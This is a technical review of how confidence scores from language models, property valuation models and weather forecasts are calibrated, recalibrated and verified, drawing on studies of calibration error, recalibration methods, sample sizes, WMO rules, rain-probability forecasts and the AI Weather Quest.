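| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48, 0.04 | 0.23, 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.31, 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.21 |

The improvement is much larger on the dataset used for training. Qwen's error on grade-school mathematics stayed at 0.13. A vendor that trained its model on questions resembling a public test could therefore report a lower calibration error than customers with other questions would see.

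In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation for this gap. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions before answering. After training, the models' confidence followed their accuracy on questions close to the training data. On other subjects, it followed how consistently the model would give the same answer. Consistency is often a good guide to accuracy, but it fails for mistakes a model makes every time, which are the ones users most need to be warned about.

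RLCR, Damani and colleagues' method, uses the combined score as a reward. The model writes several answers with confidences, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B. Calibration error fell, but AUROC didn't improve. The model lowered the confidence it usually stated without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped by 39% and its average confidence by only 10%.

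The cause is that a model can only learn from numbers it tries. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated less than 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right and writes either 95 or 50. The expected reward for writing 50 is higher by 0.45², or about 0.20. But the push towards 50 in each training step is proportional to:

ε(1 − ε) × 0.20

Here ε is the probability that the model writes 50. The push is 0.05 if the model writes 50 half the time, but only 0.002 if it does so 1% of the time. Training may therefore take very long to reach the honest number, even though a proper score rewards it most.

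*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* proposes remedying this with a preparatory stage that shows the model examples across the whole confidence scale. Each example's confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the score for that answer, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a right answer gets 70% and a wrong one 20%. The average is still 40%, so the examples don't teach the model to overstate its confidence. With this stage, all five training methods tested improved in both calibration and discrimination, while accuracy stayed about the same.

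Models also seem to be poor at estimating their overall ability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports a quick experiment from December 2026 in which recent models estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their estimates were too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave a similar estimate to Haiku 5.5, a model from a lower tier. Variengien suggests that the models' picture of themselves comes more from texts about earlier models than from their own performance. A model can thus underestimate its overall ability and still be overconfident in particular answers.

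### What a comparison across vendors must hold fixed

An AVM vendor decides how to calculate its confidence score before a customer sees it, but with a language model, whoever writes the prompt makes much of that decision. A calibration result therefore describes a model under one elicitation protocol, which is the full set of choices a tester makes to obtain and check the model's confidence.

To compare vendors, a tester has to give each model the same questions and grade the answers with the same answer key and grading rule. The tester also has to ask for confidence on the same scale and at the same point, either with the answer or in a separate request, and allow each model the same tools and number of attempts. Reasoning settings are harder to match because vendors define them differently, so the tester should at least report them and the exact model version.

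Testers also need a rule for handling refusals. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% when the tester passed its refusals to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 56% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Under the first rule, a calibration test would mix two models' confidences under one name. Dropping refused or unreadable answers can also distort results. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut their logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If models fail to give usable answers most often on the hardest questions, dropping those questions makes every model look better.

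A test that gives every model the same prompt may still be unfair, because the prompt can suit one vendor's model better than another's. The *ConfidenceBench* prompt, for example, mentions 100, 50 and 25 as reference points and gives 75 in its sample reply. Models often stated 25% on questions that only someone who had been there could answer, even though they guessed right far more often than that. A model that copies numbers from the prompt will do well or badly depending on which numbers the tester included.

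In Dai and Wang's results, GPT-5.2 led Llama 4 Maverick in efficiency by 0.10 with the scale from 0 to 100, but by 0.06 with the scale from 0 to 20. The order stayed the same, but for two closely matched models, the choice of scale might decide which one ranks higher.

One response is to let each vendor choose its own prompt before the test. The results then show the model at its best, which is useful to customers who will adopt the same prompt, but they are a weaker guide to the confidence that users who write their own prompts will see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead call for standardized prompts, which would make results from different studies comparable but would not remove the possible unfairness.

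A tester can run every model on several common prompts, fixed in advance and varied in scale and wording, and also on one prompt nominated by each vendor. Publishing all the results would show whether a lead holds when the prompt changes. If one vendor leads on some of the common prompts and another leads on the rest, the results don't justify ranking them, though they can still show a customer which prompt to use with each model.

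## Translating a vendor's scores into observed frequencies

A buyer can compare vendors without getting them to agree on a prompt, a scale or a formula. The buyer, or a third party working for several buyers, records every score a vendor issues, waits for the outcomes, and replaces each score with the frequency observed for it. If valuations marked "High" have fallen within 10% of the sale price 72% of the time, the buyer reads "High" as 72%. This is called recalibration, and the table or curve that turns scores into frequencies is called a map. Recalibration works for letters, stars and numbers, and it puts all vendors on one scale if the buyer uses the same event and reference outcome for each.

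The buyer can't avoid waiting for outcomes. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that two models can state identical confidences while one is right far less often, and that their records look the same without an answer key. Using a second language model as a judge helps only if it can supply the correct answers, in which case it serves as an answer key with some errors.

For a language model, the record should contain the exact answer the buyer graded, since another run may produce a different one. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled models repeatedly and found that questions with a wrong first answer had success rates from 0% to 100%.

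### Fitting a map to a hundred sales

Suppose a lender has recorded 100 sales for one AVM vendor, 20 at each of five raw scores. The last three columns give the probability each method assigns to each score.

| Raw score | Within 10% of sale price | Binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| 60 | 11 of 20 | 55% | 50% | 44% |
| 70 | 9 of 20 | 45% | 50% | 57% |
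| 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| 90 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| Brier score on these sales | 0.240 (raw score read as a percentage) | 0.215 | 0.216 | 0.220 |

The simplest method is binning, in which the lender groups the sales by score and replaces each score with its group's hit rate. Here every score has its own group, but a vendor that used all the numbers from 0 to 100 would need wider groups. Binning gives a score of 60 a higher hit rate than a score of 70, probably by luck, because a rate near 50% measured on 20 sales is typically off by 11 points.

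Isotonic regression finds the curve with the smallest squared error on these sales among those that never fall as the score rises. The standard procedure, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, works upwards from the lowest score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher score has the lower hit rate. It merges the 11 of 20 at 60 with the 9 of 20 at 70 to give 20 of 40, so both scores translate to 50%. If the merged rate had been below the 30% hit rate of the group at 50, the algorithm would have merged that group as well.

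Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The lender chooses the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Here, a is about 0.05 and b is about −3.23. The curve also covers scores the vendor has not yet issued; a score of 75, for example, becomes 63%.

The Brier scores in the last row favour the more flexible methods, because each method is scored on the sales it was fitted to. A fair comparison needs new cases. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) took the stated confidences of some language models, fitted maps to half of them and tested the maps on the other half. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the raw ECE was 0.18. Platt scaling cut it to 0.03 and isotonic regression to 0.08, but binning raised it to 0.23. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*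 (2026) warns that binning and isotonic regression tend to overfit on test sets of the size common in software engineering.

Isotonic regression works better than Platt scaling when the true curve isn't S-shaped. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated the token probabilities of five open models on mathematics problems, and isotonic regression often gave the largest improvement. Fifty graded examples were enough to help a lot. But recalibration can also make a good score worse. For Llama-3.2-3B, isotonic regression raised the ECE of one confidence measure from 0.055 to 0.076. A buyer with a few dozen outcomes is usually safer with Platt scaling, and should check on new cases that the recalibrated score is better calibrated than the raw one.

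### What a map cannot change

A strictly increasing recalibration map keeps the cases in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt curves to 22 model-task pairs, and all 22 were increasing. A user who kept only the most confident third of the answers would therefore have kept the same answers before and after recalibration.

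Isotonic regression can give two cases with different vendor scores the same value, but it never reverses their order. In the example, the tie between 60 and 70 raises the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.695 only because the estimates scored 60 happened to do better than those scored 70. The gain would probably disappear on new sales. To improve the ranking, a buyer has to add information that the vendor's score leaves out, such as the county a house is in.

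### Property scores mapped from outside the model

Cagan's method for computing an FSD both maps the vendor's score and adds such information. Cagan first groups past sales by the vendor's raw score, because the spread of errors fell steadily as the score rose but barely differed between states, land uses or price quartiles. The chances in this table assume normally distributed errors.

| Raw score | FSD | Chance of being within 10% |
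|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.6% | 34% |
| 67 | 18.5% | 41% |
| 98 | 10.4% | 66% |

A lender who took 98 to mean near certainty would have been wrong about one house in three.

Cagan then splits each score group by state, county, land use and price tier. At a raw score of 80, the FSD was 14.2% for California and 12.9% for Orange County. Two houses with the same score can therefore get different FSDs, which a mapping based on the score alone wouldn't allow. A group needs at least 100 sales to get its own FSD. Wisconsin had only 59 at a score of 80, so a house there with that score would get the national FSD for it.

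The splitting can produce FSDs that are too small, so Cagan checks them for each state and county. He divides each error by the FSD assigned to that house and measures the spread of the results, which should be 1. If the spread is 1.05, the errors are 5% larger than the FSDs imply, and Cagan multiplies all the FSDs in that county by 1.05.

An and Gao describe a smaller map for Fannie Mae's score, which was already a probability. They group houses scored 15% to 25%, 25% to 35% and so on, and calculate the standard deviation of the errors in each group. A user can then look up the FSD for any score in the resulting table. They suggest building the table from the same sales that produced the scoring formula, but this will tend to make the FSDs too small, so later sales would be a better basis.

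### Correcting weather forecasts from their own record

Meteorologists have far more outcomes to work with. *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting forecasts three and four weeks ahead, a range at which weather models often do worse than long-run averages. The raw forecast comes from running a model many times with slight variations. If next month's temperature at a given place falls below a threshold in 30 of 100 runs, the raw probability is 30%.

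Probabilistic bias correction makes two separate adjustments to this number and averages them:

- *Debias++* compares past forecasts with past weather at the same place and time of year. If the model has given cool weeks an average chance of 30% and they occurred 22% of the time, it subtracts 8 points from the new forecast. It uses 20 years of data and chooses how many days around the date to include by testing which window worked best over the previous three years.
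- *Persistence++* is a regression that predicts the outcome from the model's probability, two recent observations and the long-run frequency.

The corrected probabilities can contradict each other, for example by making "below 10 degrees" more likely than "below 12 degrees". Isotonic regression, applied across thresholds instead of across scores, removes these reversals. The researchers refitted the whole system for every day of the test, using only data that would have been available that day.

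The method was tested on forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather centre, for 2016 to 2024. ECMWF already corrects its forecasts by comparing each run with the model's own past range. Compared with that correction, the new method raised skill by 26% to 38% for temperature and 16% to 33% for air pressure, and it raised rainfall skill from near zero to consistently positive. Rainfall forecasts improved in 98% of map squares. The method also tripled the skill of ECMWF's AI model for rainfall in week three, and a blend of corrected forecasts later won a real-time competition. These percentages are large partly because forecasts this far ahead have little skill to begin with.

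A buyer of AVM or language-model scores can't copy all of this, because the method relies on reruns. ECMWF regularly reruns its current model for the same calendar dates in each of the past 20 years, so even a new version has a long record. An AVM vendor can do something similar by valuing houses as of a past date with later sales hidden. Rerunning a language model on old questions is riskier, since the answers may have entered its training data.

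### How many outcomes a map needs

Suppose a vendor states 90% and the true rate is 85%. A tester wants to accuse an honest vendor no more than 5% of the time and to catch this one 80% of the time. The number of outcomes needed at that score is approximately:

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true one.

| Stated | True | Outcomes needed |
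|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 |
| 90% | 88% | about 1,850 |
| 99% | 98% | about 980 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | about 9,900 |

These are outcomes at one score level, and a full map has several. In a rural county with 120 sales a year, a quarter of them scoring around 90, the tester would need more than ten years to collect 316 outcomes at that level. With one year's 30 sales, the tester could reliably detect that the vendor's scores were too high only if the true rate were about 72% or lower. Cagan's practical answer is to add sales from a larger area until there are enough, though the larger area may differ from the county.

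Auditing a vendor is harder still when its system rarely fails. The last two rows of the table both describe a vendor whose error rate is double what it states, and the number of outcomes needed is roughly ten divided by the stated error rate. Wang proves more generally that no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself when a test is so small that its expected number of errors is below about one.

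In narrow professional work, the time needed for grading usually limits how many answers can be graded. Suppose a law firm wants 316 graded answers at a stated confidence of 90%, and its language model gives that confidence on two questions in five. The firm needs about 790 questions. If a lawyer takes 15 minutes to check each answer, the grading takes nearly 200 hours, and a new model version could make the results out of date.

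A tester who can choose which cases to grade needs fewer outcomes if they concentrate on the most informative confidence levels, as Wang shows. The law firm could, for example, grade only answers given at 90% confidence if that is the level at which it stops checking them.

### Why small samples make vendors look miscalibrated

Testing every score level at once gives even a perfectly calibrated vendor a nonzero expected calibration error (ECE), because chance gaps between stated and observed frequencies add to it. If the vendor's confidences are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and grouped into ten equally filled bins, its ECE will be about 0.07 on 200 cases and 0.007 on 20,000.

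*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias also differs between vendors tested on the same cases. A vendor that always gives the same score can therefore get a lower ECE than an equally well calibrated one whose scores vary.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias with simulated models whose true calibration error they knew. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width. Their own estimator uses the largest number of equally filled bins for which the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. Across ten image classifiers, choosing by ordinary ECE gave the right recalibration method for three, while choosing by their estimator gave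 it for seven.

Another remedy is to estimate how much of the measured error is due to chance and subtract it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends this for formal tests, because tests using the uncorrected measure reject well-calibrated models too often. The corrected figure can be slightly negative, which means no error was detectable.

Reliability diagrams have a related weakness: they can change greatly with the number of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows three very different diagrams of the same 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, drawn with 9, 10 and 11 bins. The paper's alternative, CORP, plots the isotonic regression curve. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm sets the bins, so nobody can pick the number of bins that makes a vendor look good.

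CORP also shows how far the curve could stray from the diagonal by chance if the stated probabilities were right. The software simulates outcomes from those probabilities many times and draws a band that contains 90% of the resulting curves at each point. A curve well outside the band is evidence of miscalibration. The simulation treats cases as independent, so the band is too narrow when outcomes move together, as house sales do in a falling market.

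CORP splits the Brier score by comparing the original forecasts with versions recalibrated by isotonic regression. The improvement in the score after recalibration measures miscalibration, which a buyer might be able to correct.

| Rain forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.200 |
| Reference based on past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.212 |
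| ECMWF's ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.214 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.189 |

ECMWF's raw ensemble is the worst of the four as issued, but second best after recalibration. A buyer who plans to build a map should therefore compare vendors on the last column, while one who will use the scores as issued should compare them on the first. The last column is somewhat too favorable because the map was fitted and scored on the same 86 days. For the same reason, the miscalibration term is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated vendor. CORP removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but a reader still needs the band to judge how much of the miscalibration could be due to chance.

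### Where the translation fails

**The mix of cases changes.** Suppose estimates with a score of 80 are within 10% for 85% of suburban houses and 55% of rural ones. A record that is nine-tenths suburban gives a map value of 82%. If the lender expands until half its loans are rural, the true figure drops to 70%, although neither the vendor nor the map has changed. If the lender has recorded which houses are rural, it can reweight the old sales to match the new mix.

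Ma and colleagues measured this effect by fitting a map on one set of math problems and applying it to another. Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of the easier set right and 35% of the harder one.

| Map fitted on | Used on | ECE without a map | ECE with this map | ECE with a map from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder set | Easier set | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Easier set | Harder set | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

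The map from the harder set lowered the model's confidence too much for easy problems and doubled the error. The map from the easier set helped on hard problems, but not nearly enough.

**When the vendor updates its model**, old outcomes describe a system that no longer exists. In Ma and colleagues' most extreme result, applying a map fitted to Qwen3-4B to another company's model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised Llama's ECE on the easier problems from 0.17 to about 0.62. Qwen's raw confidences were almost all close to 100%, so its record probably held little information about the slightly lower confidences Llama produced. An update from the same vendor will usually change less, but the buyer can't know that in advance.

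Cagan's method lets a firm rebuild the map without knowing what the vendor changed, but the firm still has to notice the change. It can do so by sending the vendor the same few hundred cases every month and comparing the answers and scores. With an AVM, the firm should request values as of a fixed past date, because new sales data would otherwise change the results even if the model stayed the same.

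**Outcomes exist only for some cases.** Cagan's record contains only houses that sold, but lenders also use AVMs for refinancing, where there is no sale. The lender's decisions can distort the record too. Suppose 80 of 100 estimates at some score are good, and the lender refuses ten loans because the AVM valued the house far too low. If those sales fall through, the record will contain 80 good estimates out of 90, or 89% instead of 80%. If a company checks only the chatbot answers that look suspicious, its map will understate how often the chatbot is right.

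To correct this, the buyer needs outcomes for a random sample of the missing cases, not more data of the same kind. For example, the buyer could order appraisals on one in ten of the refused loans and count each of those cases ten times in the map. However, an appraisal is a different reference outcome from a sale price.

**A map that is accurate on average can be wrong for subgroups.** Suppose a score of 80% is right 90% of the time for houses and 70% of the time for flats. If the record holds equal numbers of each, the map will look accurate at that score, but a lender that specialises in flats will be overconfident by ten points on every loan scored 80%. Making a separate map for each subgroup fixes this only if there is enough data. As Wang notes, a subgroup that makes up 5% of cases needs 20 times as many cases in total, so the 316 outcomes from the earlier example become about 6,300.

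A search for badly calibrated subgroups can find gaps that are due only to chance. If a perfectly calibrated vendor scores every case at 80% in 40 subgroups of 50 cases each, the observed frequency in the worst subgroup will typically be about 12 points below the score. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) tests for this by randomly shuffling the outcomes and repeating the search. In the six combinations of dataset and model that it checked, the real data had larger gaps than the shuffled data, so the gaps were not just noise. A buyer can use the same check, or avoid the search by naming the important subgroups before looking at the outcomes.

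### How often to refit

Probabilistic bias correction updates its map from scores to observed frequencies every day, while Cagan's FSD tables are updated every six months, with three months or a year as alternatives. Wang calculates how long a map lasts by dividing the error a user can tolerate by the speed at which calibration drifts. If a lender can accept five points of error and the scores drift by one point a month, the map lasts five months. Wang estimates that maps last months for medical AI but only hours for financial trading.

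The drift rate is usually unknown at first, so a lender has to estimate it by comparing each month's outcomes with the map. It also has to collect enough outcomes between refits. At 50 outcomes a month for a given score, six months provide 300, about enough to notice a five-point error. Refitting every month on only the latest 50 would mostly add noise, since a rate near 85% measured on 50 cases is typically off by five points. Daily refitting works for weather forecasts because each day's data is added to a 20-year record.

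Most buyers can reasonably refit the map every three to six months, and also whenever the vendor announces a new version, scores on the monthly test cases change, or the mix of cases changes noticeably. After a new version, the buyer should stop relying on the old map until new outcomes confirm it. Rerunning past cases can supply those outcomes quickly. Without reruns, the buyer can start with a Platt curve fitted to the first 50 or so results and treat its probabilities as provisional.

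## How weather forecasts from different providers are verified

Weather centres share the work of checking their forecasts, whereas a lender that wants to check an AVM vendor's scores has to collect the sale prices itself. The weather centres score their forecasts with the same formulas and send the results every month to a centre that publishes them side by side. Outsiders can check forecasts too. They need only a daily record of a provider's predictions and the readings from a public rain gauge.

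### What weather centres have to report

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets the verification rules in its *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System* (WMO, 2023, updated June 2024). They apply to forecasting centres that WMO has designated, not to apps or television channels. The table shows the main rules for centres that obtain probabilities from repeated runs of a global model (an ensemble).

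| Part of the test | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the error of the average run and the spread of the runs | Mandatory |
| Reliability tables | Counts of how often each stated probability came true | Recommended |
| Reference outcome | The centre's own analysis of the weather, on a common grid | Mandatory, except for precipitation |
| Reference outcome for precipitation | Readings from a common network of surface stations | Recommended |
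| Reference forecast | One climatology (a set of long-run frequencies) that all centres download | Mandatory |
| Reporting | Scores every month and a description of the method every year | Mandatory |

The manual also lists the events for the reliability tables. The precipitation thresholds are 1, 5, 10 and 25 mm in 24 hours, and the thresholds for temperature near the ground are 1, 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above or below normal. Each centre reports separately on the tropics and on the rest of each hemisphere. The rules therefore fix the event, the reference outcome and the population before anyone issues a forecast.

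Lead centres collect the scores. ECMWF has been the lead centre for forecasts that give a single outcome since 2011, and the Japan Meteorological Agency has that role for ensemble forecasts. WMO's *Forecast Verifications* lists another lead centre for long-range forecasts. A lead centre must supply the common climatology and station lists, keep an archive and publish charts. It must also contact any centre whose figures are missing or look suspect. WMO recommends, but doesn't require, that it offer standard scoring software.

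Enforcement depends largely on self-reporting. A centre that falls short of the minimum must tell the WMO Secretariat and publish the fact on a website. If the case reaches WMO's Congress or Executive Council, that body has to reconsider the centre's designation.

### One score from forecast to chart

Suppose a centre starts its model from the weather at midnight on 1 March and runs it four times (real ensembles have dozens of runs). For one point about 1.5 km above Germany, the runs predict temperatures of 2, 3, 4 and 7°C at midnight on 6 March. The centre's analysis for that time puts the temperature at 4°C.

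For the CRPS, the centre checks the stated chance of a temperature at or below each value. Between 2 and 3°C the stated chance is 25%, and between 3 and 4°C it is 50%, but the right answer in both ranges is 0%. Between 4 and 7°C the stated chance is 75%, and the right answer is 100%. The score is therefore:

CRPS = 0.25² × 1 + 0.50² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.50°C

The centre repeats this for every grid point north of 20°N and every five-day forecast for a date in March. In April it sends the average to the lead centre, which checks and archives it and plots it beside other centres' scores.

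Each centre verifies its own forecasts, which would worry an auditor. The reference outcome also depends partly on the centre's own model, because an analysis combines observations with a short forecast from that model. If the model runs too warm over a stretch of ocean with few instruments, the analysis will tend to be too warm there as well, and comparing the two will hide part of the forecast's error. Precipitation forecasts avoid this problem when centres verify them against gauge readings.

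WMO has a stricter arrangement for ocean waves and tropical cyclones. Centres send their forecasts to a lead centre, which calculates the scores. This requires sending much more data, but it gives the lead centre the material to find any mistake a centre makes in its own favour.

As a compromise, the recommended reliability tables contain counts instead of individual forecasts. For example, a table might show that a centre gave a 30% chance of at least 10 mm of rain on 1,000 occasions, and that this much rain fell on 240 of them. From these counts alone, the lead centre can draw a reliability diagram, calculate a Brier skill score, and estimate how much the forecasts are worth to users with different costs.

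Because these tables are optional, a centre can meet the minimum requirements for ensemble forecasts without showing whether events it forecasts at 30% happen about 30% of the time. The mandatory CRPS doesn't show this separately because, like the Brier score, it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. WMO does make reliability diagrams mandatory for seasonal forecasts.

The manual also suggests a way to allow for related outcomes, which also occur in house sales. To estimate how far a score could vary by chance, the tester recalculates it many times on random samples of the data. Because weather on successive days is related, the tester draws blocks of three days instead of single days.

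### Rain probabilities from three American providers

The WMO's exchange covers the models of designated centres, not the percentages that people see on a website. Two studies checked those percentages for American providers, but they used forecasts from 2004 to 2010, so their results don't show how reliable the same companies' percentages are now.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 forecasts for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. They copied the forecasts from The Weather Channel's website every day because they couldn't get them from an archive. They found that the company overstated the chance of rain. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23%, but it rained 18% of the time. When it gave a 20% chance for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90%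 were well calibrated.

The editing software is a plausible explanation. Forecasters at the company changed the probability only indirectly, by editing a description, such as from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". The software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the software appears to have treated all the low probabilities as nearly the same.

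The Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. In its forecasts for eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. The company believed that people would read 50% as an admission that it didn't know. But where it rains on about one day in five, a 50% chance means that rain is much more likely than usual.

In a later, larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service and the company CustomWeather. They matched 12.8 million rain probabilities with observations from 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The skill scores in the table use the observed frequency of rain as the reference.

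| Provider and lead time | Average stated chance, April–September | How often it rained, April–September | Skill, April–September | Skill, October–March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service, 1 day | 18.9% | 22.0% | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| National Weather Service, 3 days | 15.8% | 21.9% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| The Weather Channel, 1 day | 22.5% | 21.8% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| The Weather Channel, 3 days | 19.2% | 21.8% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
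| The Weather Channel, 7 days | 17.7% | 22.0% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The Weather Channel, 9 days | 24.1% | 21.9% | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| CustomWeather, 1 day | 26.0% | 32.4% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| CustomWeather, 3 days | 30.7% | 32.4% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| CustomWeather, 7 days | 28.5% | 32.6% | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| CustomWeather, 14 days | 27.6% | 32.4% | −0.20 | −0.27 |

CustomWeather's forecasts each covered 24 hours, while the other providers' covered 12, so rain fell more often in CustomWeather's forecast periods. This makes the raw Brier scores misleading. For forecasts made three days ahead in the warm half of the year, CustomWeather had a worse Brier score than the National Weather Service (0.163 against 0.133) but a higher skill score. Even the skill scores aren't fully comparable, because a provider that forecasts well over 24 hours may not do so over 12.

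The National Weather Service stated chances that were too low on average. This may be partly because its website left out chances of 0% and usually 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, as most readers probably would. Many of the Service's middle values were also about five points too low, as if 40% stood for anything between 40% and 50%.

The Weather Channel had larger gaps between the forecast chance of rain and how often it rained at some values. When it gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it gave 80%. CustomWeather used every whole percentage, and a one-point increase usually meant that rain was more likely.

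Both companies' forecasts became much worse about a week ahead, where their methods also changed. At The Weather Channel, human forecasters rarely edited forecasts beyond six days. CustomWeather's chief executive said the company's data for later days contained no real rain probabilities, so it had derived them from rainfall totals. Both companies' later probabilities were too extreme, and a user would have done better to rely on the long-run frequency of rain.

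Between the two studies, The Weather Channel's overstatement of the chance of rain in its next-day forecasts fell from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6 in the warm half of the year but grew from 1.4 to 3.2 in the cool half. By the second study, its forecasts for three to seven days ahead had become too low on average. It still avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain.

The skill of its next-day forecasts rose from 0.19 to 0.33 in the warm half and from 0.39 to 0.42 in the cool half. Bickel and colleagues report a slight decline for the cool half, but they compared their next-day figure with the first study's same-day figure. Some of the gain may not be real, because the second study collected its forecasts five and a half hours later in the day and covered many more places.

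Bickel and colleagues concluded that The Weather Channel generally added no skill to the free government forecast. The Northeast is the fairest test because both forecasts covered the same hours with the same lead time, and the government forecast did better there in both seasons. The Weather Channel did better in only 4 of 54 combinations of region, season and lead time. Three of these were in the West, although it had to forecast three hours further ahead there.

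### The AI Weather Quest

The two American studies examined past forecasts that the providers had issued for other purposes. Since August 2025, ECMWF has run a live test, the AI Weather Quest, in which teams use AI models to forecast temperature, air pressure and precipitation around the world. Under common rules, the teams submit probabilities for two future weeks, days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32.

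ECMWF's *Evaluation System* describes the scoring. For each place and time of year, ECMWF uses 20 years of past weather to set the boundaries of five equally likely categories, for example from the coldest fifth of weeks to the warmest. Each team gives a probability for each category, and a team that knows only the long-run frequencies should give 20% to each.

The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) compares the team's forecast with those 20% probabilities:

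RPSS = 1 − Σ(Y_k − O_k)² / Σ(P_k − O_k)²

Here Y_k is the team's probability that the outcome will fall in category k or a lower one, and P_k is the same probability according to climatology. O_k is 1 if the outcome did fall there and 0 if it didn't. Climatology itself scores 0. Suppose a team gives 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, from coldest to warmest:

| Category that occurs | Team's probability for it | Team's squared error | Climatology's squared error | RPSS |
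|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 10% | 1.90 | 1.20 | −0.58 |
| Second | 10% | 1.10 | 0.60 | −0.83 |
| Middle | 20% | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Fourth | 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Warmest | 30% | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.42 |

The team gave the two coldest categories the same probability, but its squared error is larger if the coldest one occurs, because that category is further from the warm weather the team thought most likely. If the team's probabilities are exactly right, its error will average 0.70, compared with 0.80 for climatology, which gives a skill of 0.125. A low positive score on the leaderboard can therefore come from a well-calibrated forecast that contains useful information.

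To rank teams over a whole period, ECMWF adds up the errors for all places and weeks before dividing by climatology's total error. Averaging the RPSS of each place and week would reward dishonest forecasts. Climatology's error is smallest when the middle category occurs, so dividing by it separately each time would give those weeks extra weight. A team with no information could then forecast 11%, 22%, 33%, 22% and 11% for the five categories and expect a score of about 0.04, instead of the 0 it would get by forecasting climatology.

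Several other rules protect the test:

- Submissions close about two weeks before the first day they cover, so nobody can know the outcome.
- To qualify for a period's ranking, a team must submit every week for 13 weeks with the same model. It can't skip difficult weeks or switch models after a bad start.
- ECMWF publishes its scoring code and, after each period, an archive of the forecasts.

However, each team may enter three models, and ECMWF ranks the team by its best one, so a team with three equally good models has three chances to rank well by luck.

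The organiser, ECMWF, also competes, entering models under the team name AIFS. That is also the name of the AI forecasting system it began using operationally in 2025, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. ECMWF also calculates the scores and produces the weather record that forecasts are scored against. The open code and archive are a safeguard, because a rival can recalculate the ranking. But ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) lists trouble reproducing the official evaluation data among the difficulties teams reported. ECMWF also compares the forecasts with other weather records, but these comparisons don't affect the ranking.

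*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that few models beat climatology in the competition's first six months. In that time, 42 teams entered 74 models, 39 of which forecast every variable throughout at least one 13-week period. Five models had positive skill for both forecast weeks from September to November 2025, and seven did from December to February.

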